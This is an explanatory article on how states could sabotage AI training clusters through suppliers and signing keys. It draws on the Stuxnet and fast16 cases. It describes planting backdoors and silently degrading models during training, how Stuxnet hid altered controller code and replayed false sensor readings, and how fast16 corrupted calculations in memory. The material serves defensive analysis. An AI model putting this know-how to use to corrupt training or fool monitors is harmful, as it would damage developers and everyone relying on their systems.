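# State sabotage of AI compute clusters and training pipelines through supply chains and signing keys

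## How AI training clusters and signing keys work

An AI training cluster is a group of computers, often with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, that work together to produce an AI model. Sabotaging a cluster means covertly damaging, delaying or falsifying its work, as distinct from stealing information from it. Governments have sabotaged other isolated machinery before, most famously with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a state corrupted the training of a leading AI model. But states reached their earlier targets through suppliers, signing keys and unknown software flaws, and they could reach a training cluster in the same ways.

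The largest clusters are heavy industrial sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest in November 2026 as New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with about 946 at Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and about 824 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. The data center figures exclude cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's usual peak multiplier for an Amazon site is about 1.2, which would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite pictures, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

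Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the New Carlisle site has the equivalent of 818,000 NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022, and a capital cost of $39.3 billion. By Epoch AI's count, the record for chip capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A training run may use only part of a site, since the chips can be split among many jobs.

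### One training step

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts text well. Chips called accelerators, usually GPUs, do most of the arithmetic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers group these chips into 10 to 20 replicas, each holding a full copy of the model spread over thousands of GPUs.

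A step begins when software reads the next batch of training text from storage and gives each replica a different share. The GPUs run the text through the model and measure how badly it predicted each next fragment. Then they work backwards and calculate, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up a little. That number is the weight's gradient. GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas now send each other their gradients and add them up, and every replica applies the same correction. In its simplest form the update is

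w_new = w_old − η × g

where w is a weight, g the combined gradient and η the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. Real systems also keep running averages of past gradients, but the principle is the same. Every 100 steps the GPUs write a checkpoint to storage: the weights, those running averages and a bookmark in the training data, from which the run can resume after a failure. A step takes about 20 seconds, so a checkpoint comes roughly every 33 minutes.

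Because the exchange adds all the gradients together, a wrong number from one GPU can spread to every copy of the model, and the next checkpoint will save it. The exchange also makes the machines depend on one another, so in conventional training one failure stops the run and sends every GPU back to the last checkpoint. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. Their design raises that share to 80% by letting the healthy replicas continue while one recovers. An operator would have to notice sabotage among these ordinary breakdowns.

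### The layers underneath

Each layer of a cluster has its own suppliers, and the examples here are far from complete.

| Layer | What it does | Typical suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Perform most of the arithmetic | NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design them; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them |
| Memory | Holds weights and gradients beside the accelerator | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
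| Server boards | Join accelerators, processors and drives; carry the BMC | Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro, Dell; ASPEED for BMC chips |
| Firmware | Starts and controls each device | The maker of the device; AMI for many server boards |
| Networks | Carry gradients, data and administrators' commands | NVIDIA, Broadcom, Arista |
| Storage | Keeps training data and checkpoints | VAST Data and many others |
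| Software | Turns a training program into work for the chips | NVIDIA, Meta, open-source projects |
| Power | Delivers and backs up electricity | Utilities; Schneider Electric, Eaton, Vertiv |
| Cooling | Removes the heat | Vertiv, Schneider Electric |

Even a small cluster involves many of these parties. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, eight in each of 63 servers, where five organisations shared one monitoring system. GPUs within a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection. Gradients travel between servers over a fast InfiniBand-type network, training data and checkpoints use a separate storage network, and administrators use a third. The builders kept the three networks physically separate so that traffic on one would not disturb another, but the separation also helps security.

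A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server board that administrators use to control the server remotely over a management network. Through it, they can restart the server or replace its firmware even when the main processor is off. Anyone who controls the BMC therefore has access at a level below the operating system and most of the security software that runs on it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that operators put the management network in Tier 0, the class for their most sensitive systems, and vet the companies that provide the firmware.

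Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls it. It also matters in more ordinary parts, such as storage drives. In a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of drive failures to an accidental bug in the supplier's firmware. The bug left the drives able to read data but not write it, which interrupted training.

Developers usually write their training programs in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta. Beneath it, a communication library, usually NVIDIA's NCCL, exchanges gradients between GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of NCCL that Meta built to link GPUs across several buildings. The stack also includes drivers, the Linux operating system and many smaller packages, some of which come from volunteers.

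The lowest layer of a training cluster is its power and cooling. A rack of AI servers consumes between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and above 100 it needs liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, an account of work at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers also used in factories, control the pumps, valves and chillers. An attacker can stop the computing without tampering with any chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists cooling, transformers and generators as systems whose loss can take a large cluster offline.

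*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the many companies that could introduce a vulnerability into an AI chip. It says hardware backdoors are not a major concern in most security situations, but takes them seriously because of what the strongest state attackers can do. Dependence on China is a more concrete worry. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, finds that AI data centres depend on some components from China and considers those especially risky. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China, as the maker of most generators and transformers, would delay replacements after an attack. That forecast is contestable and harder to check than the dependence itself.

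### Four aims of sabotage

An attacker who has reached one of these layers may want to **stop the run** by cutting the power, wiping the checkpoints or ruining the firmware on enough machines. The operator would notice almost at once. Meta's system, for example, treats a GPU as failed after 60 seconds without a signal. If good checkpoints and working hardware survive, the operator loses half an hour of training, but if the power transformers have burnt out, the loss may be months. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore advises protecting checkpoint storage as strongly as the most privileged systems. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf, an open, military version of this kind of attack.

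**Slowing the run** is harder to recognise. One slow server delays all the others at every exchange of gradients, and a slow component often produces no error code. Such machines are also common. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59% of large jobs, in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, ran into slow components and finished about 35% late on average. Another study it cites, by Lin and colleagues, attributed most delays to unevenly divided work in the software, with faulty hardware a lesser cause. Because the studies point to different causes, operators could mistake sabotage for an ordinary problem. In Lablup's own cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job, but such a tally would not distinguish a tampered server from an unreliable one.

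A third aim is to **make the model worse without anyone noticing**. The attacker alters the training data, the arithmetic or the stored weights so that the run finishes on schedule but produces a weaker model. This is hard to detect because the defender has no correct version for comparison, and developers whose model disappoints will suspect their own design choices first. An alteration that is too crude will be noticed because it makes the error measure jump or the numbers overflow, so the attacker has to keep the effects small enough to pass for ordinary bad luck.

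An attacker who wants to **plant a backdoor**, by contrast, needs the model to work well. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in the input. The attacker can exploit it only if the victim approves the model after testing and puts it to use. The attacker therefore wants no visible effect on the training run, and may wait years to benefit.

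Stealing the weights differs from all four. A thief copies the weights, leaving the original unharmed, and can then use the model. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A saboteur may gain nothing he can use himself, and benefits only from his rival's losses or, with a backdoor, from what the rival's model later does.

Stealing a model's weights and sabotaging the model also require different access. IAPS notes that a leading model's weights run to terabytes, which makes them hard to take out unseen, so a defender can physically limit how much data may leave the building. That limit does little against sabotage, which may require only a few altered bytes going in. Some defences, such as vetting staff, help against both.

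Security specialists sort these harms into older categories. Stopping or slowing a run attacks its availability, the two subtler aims attack its integrity, and theft attacks confidentiality. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly divides attacks on AI in general into those that disrupt access to a model, make it give wrong output, or learn private information from it. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that integrity gets too little attention of the three, because market forces already push companies to keep their systems running and RAND's report, at least, has covered confidentiality. The argument about incentives is plausible, since a company notices a stopped cluster within minutes but may never notice a backdoor that serves someone else.

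### Air gaps, supply chains and zero-day exploits

The obvious protection is to air-gap the cluster, which means having no network connection between it and outside networks. A laptop with its wireless card taken out, whose owner moves files on a memory stick, is air-gapped. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for developing and training models, with stricter enclaves inside it for machines that handle the weights. The draft describes a security level that AI companies could reach by 2028 or 2029, designed to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion.

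Servers, technicians and their tools, and training data still have to cross the air gap, and much of that data comes from the public internet. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by compromising something or someone it depends on, such as a contractor, a component or a software package. For data centres, IAPS describes tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. Thiergart and colleagues extend the idea to training data, which, like a component, can be compromised before it reaches the target. They admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

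A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. If an attacker finds such a flaw and keeps it secret, everyone who uses the software is exposed, however careful they are. Installing updates promptly does not help until the maker learns of the flaw.

### Signatures and certificates

Since files must cross the gap, the operator needs to tell genuine ones from forgeries. Digital signatures make this possible for software, firmware, model files and login tokens. The publisher holds a pair of numbers, a private key (the signing key) that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing and checking work as follows.

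1. **Hash the file.** The publisher runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that boils any file down to a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 256 bits. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two files with the same one.
2. **Sign the hash with the private key.** The publisher combines the hash with the private key in a calculation that only the holder of that key can perform. The result is the signature, and it travels with the file.
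3. **Verify with the public key.** The recipient hashes the file again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits this hash. If anyone has altered the file on the way, it does not.
4. **Trust the certificate.** The recipient still has to know whose public key this is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named publisher. A company known as a certificate authority usually issues it, and the recipient's computer checks the authority's signature in the same way, up to a root key that it already trusts.

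A toy version of RSA, a standard signing method, shows steps 2 and 3 in numbers. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the file is 4. To sign, the publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To verify, the recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and again divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash of the file, so the signature is valid. If someone had swapped in a file whose hash is 5, the remainder would not match the hash and the check would fail.

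The trick works because 33 is 3 × 11. Anyone who knows those two factors can calculate the private 7 from the public 3. Factoring 33 is easy, but real RSA keys use a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one of those on existing computers. An attacker is therefore far better off stealing the private key than trying to calculate it.

On an ordinary computer, the list of root keys comes with the operating system. For firmware, the manufacturer often fixes its public key, or a hash of it, in the chip, which is simpler and harder to change. The chip then will not start code whose signature does not match. An AI company can also act as its own authority and sign its code and checkpoints with keys it controls.

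A valid signature proves only that someone used a particular private key to sign that exact file. The signer may not be the publisher, since signatures made with a stolen key also verify. The file may also be harmful, because the recipient's check will succeed even if the publisher signed a program with a serious flaw or an intruder slipped code into the program before it was signed.

The draft from Thiergart and colleagues allows only signed code to run in the enclaves that hold the weights, and requires testing before anyone signs. Testers could catch harmful code at that stage, but the signature itself only guarantees that the file has not changed since it was signed. If a saboteur corrupted a training run before its checkpoint was signed, the checkpoint would still carry a valid signature.

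## How Stuxnet reached an isolated plant through its contractors

In the 2000s, Iran built a heavily guarded uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, about 300 kilometres south of Tehran. Although the plant had no connection to the internet, the Stuxnet malware interfered with its equipment from about 2007 to 2010. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, mostly citing unnamed officials and intelligence sources. The evidence about the software itself is much better, because thousands of copies survive and specialists have analysed them.

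An enrichment plant feeds uranium, in the form of a gas, through centrifuges, tall cylinders whose rotors spin fast enough to separate the lighter and heavier kinds of uranium. Natanz grouped its centrifuges in cascades of 164. Iran's model, the IR-1, was based on an old European design that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. It never ran reliably, so a few more broken rotors would not look like an attack. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the Iranians coped by building centrifuges faster than the rotors broke and adding a protection system that cut failing machines out of a cascade while the rest kept running.

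Stuxnet had several versions, which popular accounts often mix up. The 2007 version raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and somebody had to carry it to the right computer. The 2009 and 2010 versions changed the speed of the rotors and spread by themselves.

### The 2007 version and the agent

*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help in 2004. The rest of this account comes from *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (NL Times, 2019), which summarises reporting in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. AIVD set up two companies with Iranian employees, a record of past jobs, references and contacts in the Iranian government. One never got into the Natanz plant because the Iranians found it suspicious.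 The other was an installation firm, whose engineer visited the plant several times as a technician and collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges. The developers used this information to adapt their code, and around September 2007 the engineer came back with Stuxnet on a USB stick.

The developers had started well before that. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* is mainly about a separate program that falsified scientific simulations, but it also reports that Stuxnet's control servers were registered in November 2005 and that a sabotage test in the United States succeeded in early 2006. President George W. Bush saw the results and authorised the operation.

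The code supports the account of careful reconnaissance. It was written for six cascades, each with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and it used the plant's own numbers for some of the pressure sensors. Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested it on a working cascade filled with uranium gas, since an empty centrifuge reacts quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a report for the security company Symantec, guesses that the later version took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers, but labels this speculation.

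The account of the agent is less certain. Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* reports, from the 2019 investigation, that he either installed the code himself or infected the computer of another engineer, who then carried it in unknowingly. The journalists then believed he was Iranian. In January 2024 de Volkskrant named him as Erik van Sabben, who worked in Dubai for a company that serviced Iran's oil and gas industry, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment* describes van Sabben as a Dutch engineer who installed infected equipment on water pumps, and does not mention a USB stick. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* reports that he may not have known what he was carrying. Wouter Scherpenisse,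 the researcher the school interviewed, says nobody can state with certainty that AIVD took an active part.

Accounts of the agent's nationality and method of delivery changed within five years, and it is unclear how much he knew. All of them describe an outsider with a legitimate reason to be in the building, and the code gives this some support. According to Langner's analysis, the 2007 version could not spread through a network. It took hold when someone opened an infected configuration file in the Siemens software that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. A water pump could at most have brought the code inside, and the code would still have had to reach a computer with that software. The date also fits, because someone submitted a copy of this version to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, in 2007.

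### Five companies in 2009 and 2010

By 2009 the attackers had given Stuxnet ways to spread by itself and released it at companies that did engineering work for Iranian industry. Langner suspects they made this change because they had lost access to the people who could carry the code in, or because installers they could not reach had set up the system they now meant to attack.

Researchers could identify these companies because Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it infected, recording each one's name, network and address, and the time. Each new copy carried the log, so the first entry identifies the computer where that line of infection began. For *Stuxnet* (2014), researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, collected more than 2,000 files over two years and used the logs to identify the first victims. Symantec had already used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back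 to ten initial ones at five organisations, but had not published the organisations' names.

| Company | Business | Initial infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic, Isfahan | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh, Isfahan | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | July 2009 |
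| Control-Gostar Jahed, Tehran | Industrial control systems | July 2009 |
| Kala Electric (probably) | Development and manufacture of IR-1 centrifuges | May 2010 |

Kaspersky is less sure of Kala Electric than of the others, since the logs would also fit another sanctioned company, Kala Naft. The choice of targets makes sense because automation companies send engineers with laptops to their clients and keep the clients' plans on their own networks. Stuxnet also copied information about Siemens projects from the computers it infected, so a company like Foolad Technic may have been worth attacking for those plans alone.

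The attackers compiled the 2009 version on 22 June 2009, and it infected its first computer, at Foolad Technic, hours later. Kaspersky argues that this almost completely rules out a USB stick for that infection, because nobody could have carried one from the attackers to Isfahan in that time. The argument depends on the clocks of two computers, the one where the attackers compiled the program and the one it infected. Symantec puts the interval at twelve hours but warns that time zones or wrongly set clocks could distort any of these figures. A time-zone difference would hardly add enough time to deliver a USB stick, but a clock error of a week would.

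For the other initial infections, the interval ranged from six days to four weeks, long enough for someone to carry a USB stick to the site. Symantec thinks that one stick infected all three computers at Kala on 11 May 2010. Two of them recorded the infection 17 seconds apart, so either someone moved the stick very quickly or the computers' clocks disagreed.

None of this contradicts the story of the Dutch agent. Kaspersky covers only the 2009 and 2010 versions and explicitly excludes the earliest one, and NL Times also treats the release through the five companies as a later stage. The weak point is that Kaspersky traces the worm from these companies into Iranian industry and then abroad, but not into Natanz. It says only that the approach was probably successful.

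### From an office computer to the right controller

Langner divides this kind of attack into three layers. The software spreads through the **IT layer**, which consists of ordinary computers and networks. It then takes over the industrial controllers in the **control-system layer** and uses them to exploit a weakness of the machinery in the **physical layer**, where all the damage occurs. At Natanz, that weakness was the centrifuge rotor. An attacker plans in the reverse order, first identifying what will break and then working back to the computer that can break it.

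Later versions of Stuxnet used four Windows flaws for which Microsoft had no fix, and drivers signed with certificates stolen from the chip companies Realtek and JMicron. A user only had to view the contents of an infected USB stick in Windows to start the March 2010 version. Stuxnet also spread through shared folders and printers on a local network, and inside Siemens project files, which engineers routinely exchange. Infected computers on the same network compared versions and shared the newest one, so an update could reach a machine without its own internet connection.

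The purpose of all this was to reach the Windows laptops that engineers use to reprogram programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Symantec assumes that Stuxnet usually made the last step to these laptops on a USB stick, since they often aren't connected to any network.

From there the code checked whether it had found the right plant. It looked for a particular Siemens controller model, then searched that controller's configuration for at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. If it found them, it installed itself and monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that their speeds were in the expected range. It ignored controllers that failed the test, so it could infect thousands of computers at a steelworks and still target only one enrichment plant.

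### Why the controllers ran altered logic

A PLC has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on a laptop and load it over a cable. After they unplug the laptop, the controller runs the program repeatedly from top to bottom. The Siemens software on the laptop used a single library file for all communication with the controller, and Stuxnet replaced that file with its own. The replacement forwarded calls to 93 of the original library's 109 functions and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read and wrote the controller's program.

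Stuxnet used these functions to insert its own code at the start of the controller's program, so that this code ran first in every cycle and could control whether the rest ran. An engineer who checked the controller from the infected laptop saw only the original program, because the substitute file removed the added code from what the controller sent back. If the engineer sent a corrected program, the file infected it before it reached the controller.

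The controller could not distinguish these additions from the engineer's own work because they arrived over the normal programming connection in the normal format. Langner stresses that at this level Stuxnet exploited only features that Siemens had built for its customers, not programming errors. Exploitable features are worse for the defender than bugs, since a manufacturer can fix a bug in weeks but may need years to redesign a product. According to Langner, an attacker could also have sent code directly to a controller on a network, without an engineer's laptop. By 2013 Siemens had repaired one of the weaknesses in its engineering software, two years after the fact, but several others remained open.

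A signature check in the controller would have reliably stopped Stuxnet only if the engineers had kept the signing key on a clean machine, separate from the infected laptop, and someone had examined each program there before signing it.

### Two ways to break a rotor

The 2007 version attacked the centrifuges through the plant's protection system. Valves around each centrifuge allowed the system to isolate one that had begun to vibrate. Isolating several in the same stage raised the gas pressure in the others, so the Iranians had given each stage an exhaust valve that opened when a sensor reported too much pressure. During an attack, Stuxnet closed the valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out. Langner believes, with some reservation, that Stuxnet also altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the small controllers operating the exhaust valves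 registered any pressure as normal and never opened them.

Rising pressure strains the rotors. If it had gone on long enough, the gas would have solidified and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Stuxnet monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack before that happened. A rotor that breaks early, some time after the attack, leaves much less evidence of the cause. Symantec examined a disabled copy of this code in later versions of Stuxnet and found that it repeatedly waited about 35 days, then interfered for seven minutes.

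In 2009 the attackers targeted a different system, which controls the motors. Roughly once a month, Stuxnet changed the rotors' speed. It alternated between running them about a third faster than normal for fifteen minutes and slowing them almost to a standstill before bringing them back up, which took fifty minutes. A rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds below its working speed and may break each time it passes through them.

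This version did not interfere with the protection system. When rotors broke, the plant isolated the affected centrifuges as usual and kept running, and the engineers had to work out why they were losing more centrifuges than before. Zero Day also describes the aim as slowing the programme until Iran returned to negotiations, through gradual damage whose cause the engineers could not pinpoint.

### What the operators saw

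Before an attack, the 2007 version recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then played them back in a loop throughout the attack. The plant's legitimate program kept running in the controller, but it received the recorded values, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The control room screens showed a cascade operating normally, and the automatic alarms did not go off because they relied on the same values.

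The most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, according to Langner, is that the rotor-speed attack used the same trick. In his analysis, this later code suspended the controller's legitimate program. The monitoring software read speeds from the controller's memory, which nothing was updating any more, so it kept showing the last normal speed. A rotor's speed hardly varies in normal operation, so a frozen number would not arouse suspicion. Symantec describes a different mechanism, in which Stuxnet recorded the normal speeds and fed them to Siemens's monitoring software through the substitute library. An operator would have seen a normal speed either way, provided that Natanz used that software at all. Langner could not find it on any screen in footage of the control rooms.

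The later version ran a greater risk of detection. It blocked a controller's normal program for up to an hour, which an experienced engineer with diagnostic tools would eventually have noticed. It also changed the speed of at least 164 machines at once, making a noise that Langner thinks staff in the hall could have heard if they had taken off their ear protection.

### Discovery and escape

On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported a program that spread through a previously unknown flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts. On 6 August Symantec reported that the program altered industrial controllers. By then the rotor-speed attack had been spreading for a year. A sample of the 2007 version had been on VirusTotal since that year, but nobody recognised it as malicious until six years later, with the help of what researchers had learnt from later versions. The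 attackers had switched off the old pressure code but left it in the new versions. Langner calls this poor operational security, and without the leftover code the earlier attack might still be unknown.

Langner shows that Stuxnet could not have spread from an infected controller to a laptop, because the controller held only the code for the sabotage and none of the code for spreading. This rules out the popular story that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz through a programming error when an engineer connected his laptop to an infected controller and later went online.

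The logs suggest that Stuxnet spread through the contractors. The March 2010 infection at Behpajooh began the widest outbreak. On 24 April it reached a network that Kaspersky says most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had a huge number of computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. By July this branch had reached Russia and Belarus. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September, around 60% of them in Iran. Stuxnet travelled from client to client on contractors' laptops rather than picking targets at random on the internet, and some of the clients had remote connections to offices in other countries.

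Kaspersky attributes the worm's wide spread to errors or design flaws and says the attackers lost control of it. Langner thinks they expected the spread and accepted it, since infected computers reported back to them and might even have led them to secret nuclear sites. The code did include some limits. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers, and it was set to stop spreading by USB stick in June 2012. These limits did not contain it. The attackers may well have wanted the worm to travel from contractor to contractor, but they are unlikely to have wanted it to reach an antivirus company in Minsk. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet was discovered because it crashed machines outside the plant.

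### How much damage it did

Most reports estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, though Iran has no reason to publish the true number. Erasmus School of Law gives an estimate of about 1,000 and a delay of several years, and IO+'s *operation stuxnet the cyber attack that changed warfare forever* gives nearly a thousand. Bob's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* gives about 2,000.

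The best outside evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz and reported problems there in 2009. Inspectors can count the centrifuges in a hall, but they can't tell from a count why a machine failed. Langner cautions that the 2009 problems could in theory have had a different cause, because nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. IR-1 centrifuges also broke down often without sabotage. The timing gives good reason to suspect Stuxnet, but I don't think the evidence supports a stronger claim about any particular number of centrifuges.

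The length of the delay is even less certain. Langner estimates two years, but he also considers it beyond dispute that Stuxnet neither destroyed a substantial number of centrifuges nor significantly reduced Iran's output of enriched uranium. A two-year delay is hard to explain by broken machines alone. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, enough to replace a loss of 1,000 five times over. Langner also notes that Pakistan still built a bomb after an earthquake destroyed some 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981.

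If Stuxnet set Iran back years, it must have done so mainly by wasting the engineers' time and undermining their confidence. They would have searched for faults in the rotors, the control system and their own work, using instruments that gave false readings. Zero Day says that Stuxnet's discovery did further harm because the Iranians then began to distrust their equipment. That is plausible, but inspection reports can't confirm it. The claim in NL Times that the plant took years to recover from sabotage in 2007 has especially little support, since Langner does not know whether the pressure attack had any effect.

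### The limits of an air gap

Langner is scathing about people who recommend air gaps as the remedy for attacks like Stuxnet. A contractor with permission to enter can plug his laptop directly into the controller, so the traffic never passes through a firewall. The guards at Natanz could check his identity but not the contents of his laptop. Requiring contractors to use laptops that never leave the site would close this route, but the engineers would still need to bring in project files, which could also carry Stuxnet.

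He overstates the point slightly, because the air gap did constrain the attackers. They could not count on a live connection to the laptops that programmed the controllers, so they had to build every decision into the code in advance. That required reconnaissance and a realistic test plant, and it left them unable to correct mistakes. The pressure attack depended on so many details that changing the layout of the cascades, as Iran later did, would have made it useless.

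The attackers also could not call off the attack, because Stuxnet had no way to remove its code from an infected controller on command. The Iranians would have had to reprogram the controller from a clean computer. After Iran blocked the connections between infected machines and the attackers' servers in August 2010, the attackers could no longer track or update the worm. They could not stop others from studying it either. Langner expected imitators to spend much less, because he attributes well over half of Stuxnet's development cost to hiding the attack, an expense that attackers who do not mind discovery can avoid.

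### What does not depend on centrifuges

An AI training cluster also relies on contractors, who bring laptops and software updates when they service its chillers, switches and backup power. Their employers are probably easier to break into than the cluster. Langner points out that such people far outnumber disloyal insiders and can help an attacker without knowing it. Background checks would not find them, because they have done nothing wrong.

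The attackers also needed exact knowledge of the plant, which was hard to get because the Iranians had built a control system at Natanz unlike any other. Ordinary industrial sites use similar equipment from a handful of suppliers, and Langner warns that an engineer who knows one power station can apply most of that knowledge to the next. Data centre cooling systems are probably closer to power stations than to Natanz. A data centre's training software may be harder to learn from outside because developers change it often, and a saboteur who relies on last month's configuration risks failing as the pressure attack did.

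Small, repeated damage hid the sabotage because centrifuges broke all the time, as GPUs and drives do in a large cluster. The engineers at Natanz had thousands of spares but could not explain the failures. An operator who keeps the broken parts and looks for patterns in when and where they failed has at least a chance of noticing sabotage.

Defenders can do more about the false readings than about any other feature of the attack. The control room at Natanz relied on values that passed through the infected controllers, so both the screens and the alarms were wrong. A vibration sensor or power meter, wired to a computer that shared nothing with those controllers, could have shown that the motors were changing speed while the screens showed a steady speed.

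## How fast16 falsified scientific calculations

Fast16, malware from 2005, attacked scientific simulations by altering the arithmetic inside engineering software, which then ran normally and gave wrong answers. At Natanz, a separate sensor on the centrifuges could have shown that the operators' screens were wrong, but a simulation offers nothing comparable to measure because it replaces an experiment that is too costly, dangerous or conspicuous to carry out. Fast16 is the closest known precedent for corrupting a training run, although it had nothing to do with AI and its effect on the victims is unknown.

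### Twenty years unnoticed

The name fast16 first became public in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on how to avoid interfering with another state's operation. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

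The leak did not include the malware. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal (in October 2017, according to Zero Day), and Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found it in 2019. SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026) explains that he was looking for early malware with a built-in scripting language. He connected one unremarkable program to the leak because it contained a file path, left over from its development, with the word "fast16" in it.

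He and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, did not publish their findings until April 2026. The code looks like a rootkit, a common kind of malware that hides deep in the operating system, and most human analysts who saw it stopped at that conclusion. Five leading AI models also stopped there when the researchers asked them to analyse the code unaided, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a repost of SentinelOne's follow-up study. The models were more useful as assistants, cutting three weeks of expert work to eight or ten hours. Even in 2026, only one of VirusTotal's many scanners flagged the program as malicious, and with limited confidence.

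### From the disk to the wrong answer

Fast16 has two main parts, a carrier program and a driver. The carrier installs itself on a Windows computer, copies itself to others nearby and installs the driver. A driver is software that runs inside the operating system with more privileges than ordinary programs. Fast16's driver sits between the disk and the rest of the system, so it can change a program's instructions as Windows reads them into memory.

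The driver checked only programs built with Intel's compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. It compared them with 101 rules, each describing a short pattern of instructions. When it found a match, it either recorded an address or inserted a detour to fast16's own code.

These changes existed only in memory. The program's file on disk stayed as its maker had shipped it, so reinstalling the program would not have helped, and the file would have passed a signature check on any clean computer.

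SentinelOne ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more of them. It proposed three possible targets: LS-DYNA, an American program for simulating crashes and explosions; PKPM, which Chinese engineers use to design buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, a similar program. The case for AUTODYN rests mainly on Symantec's work. SentinelOne has since dropped PKPM and MOHID, because the rules changed LS-DYNA in a meaningful sequence but matched only haphazard fragments of the other two.

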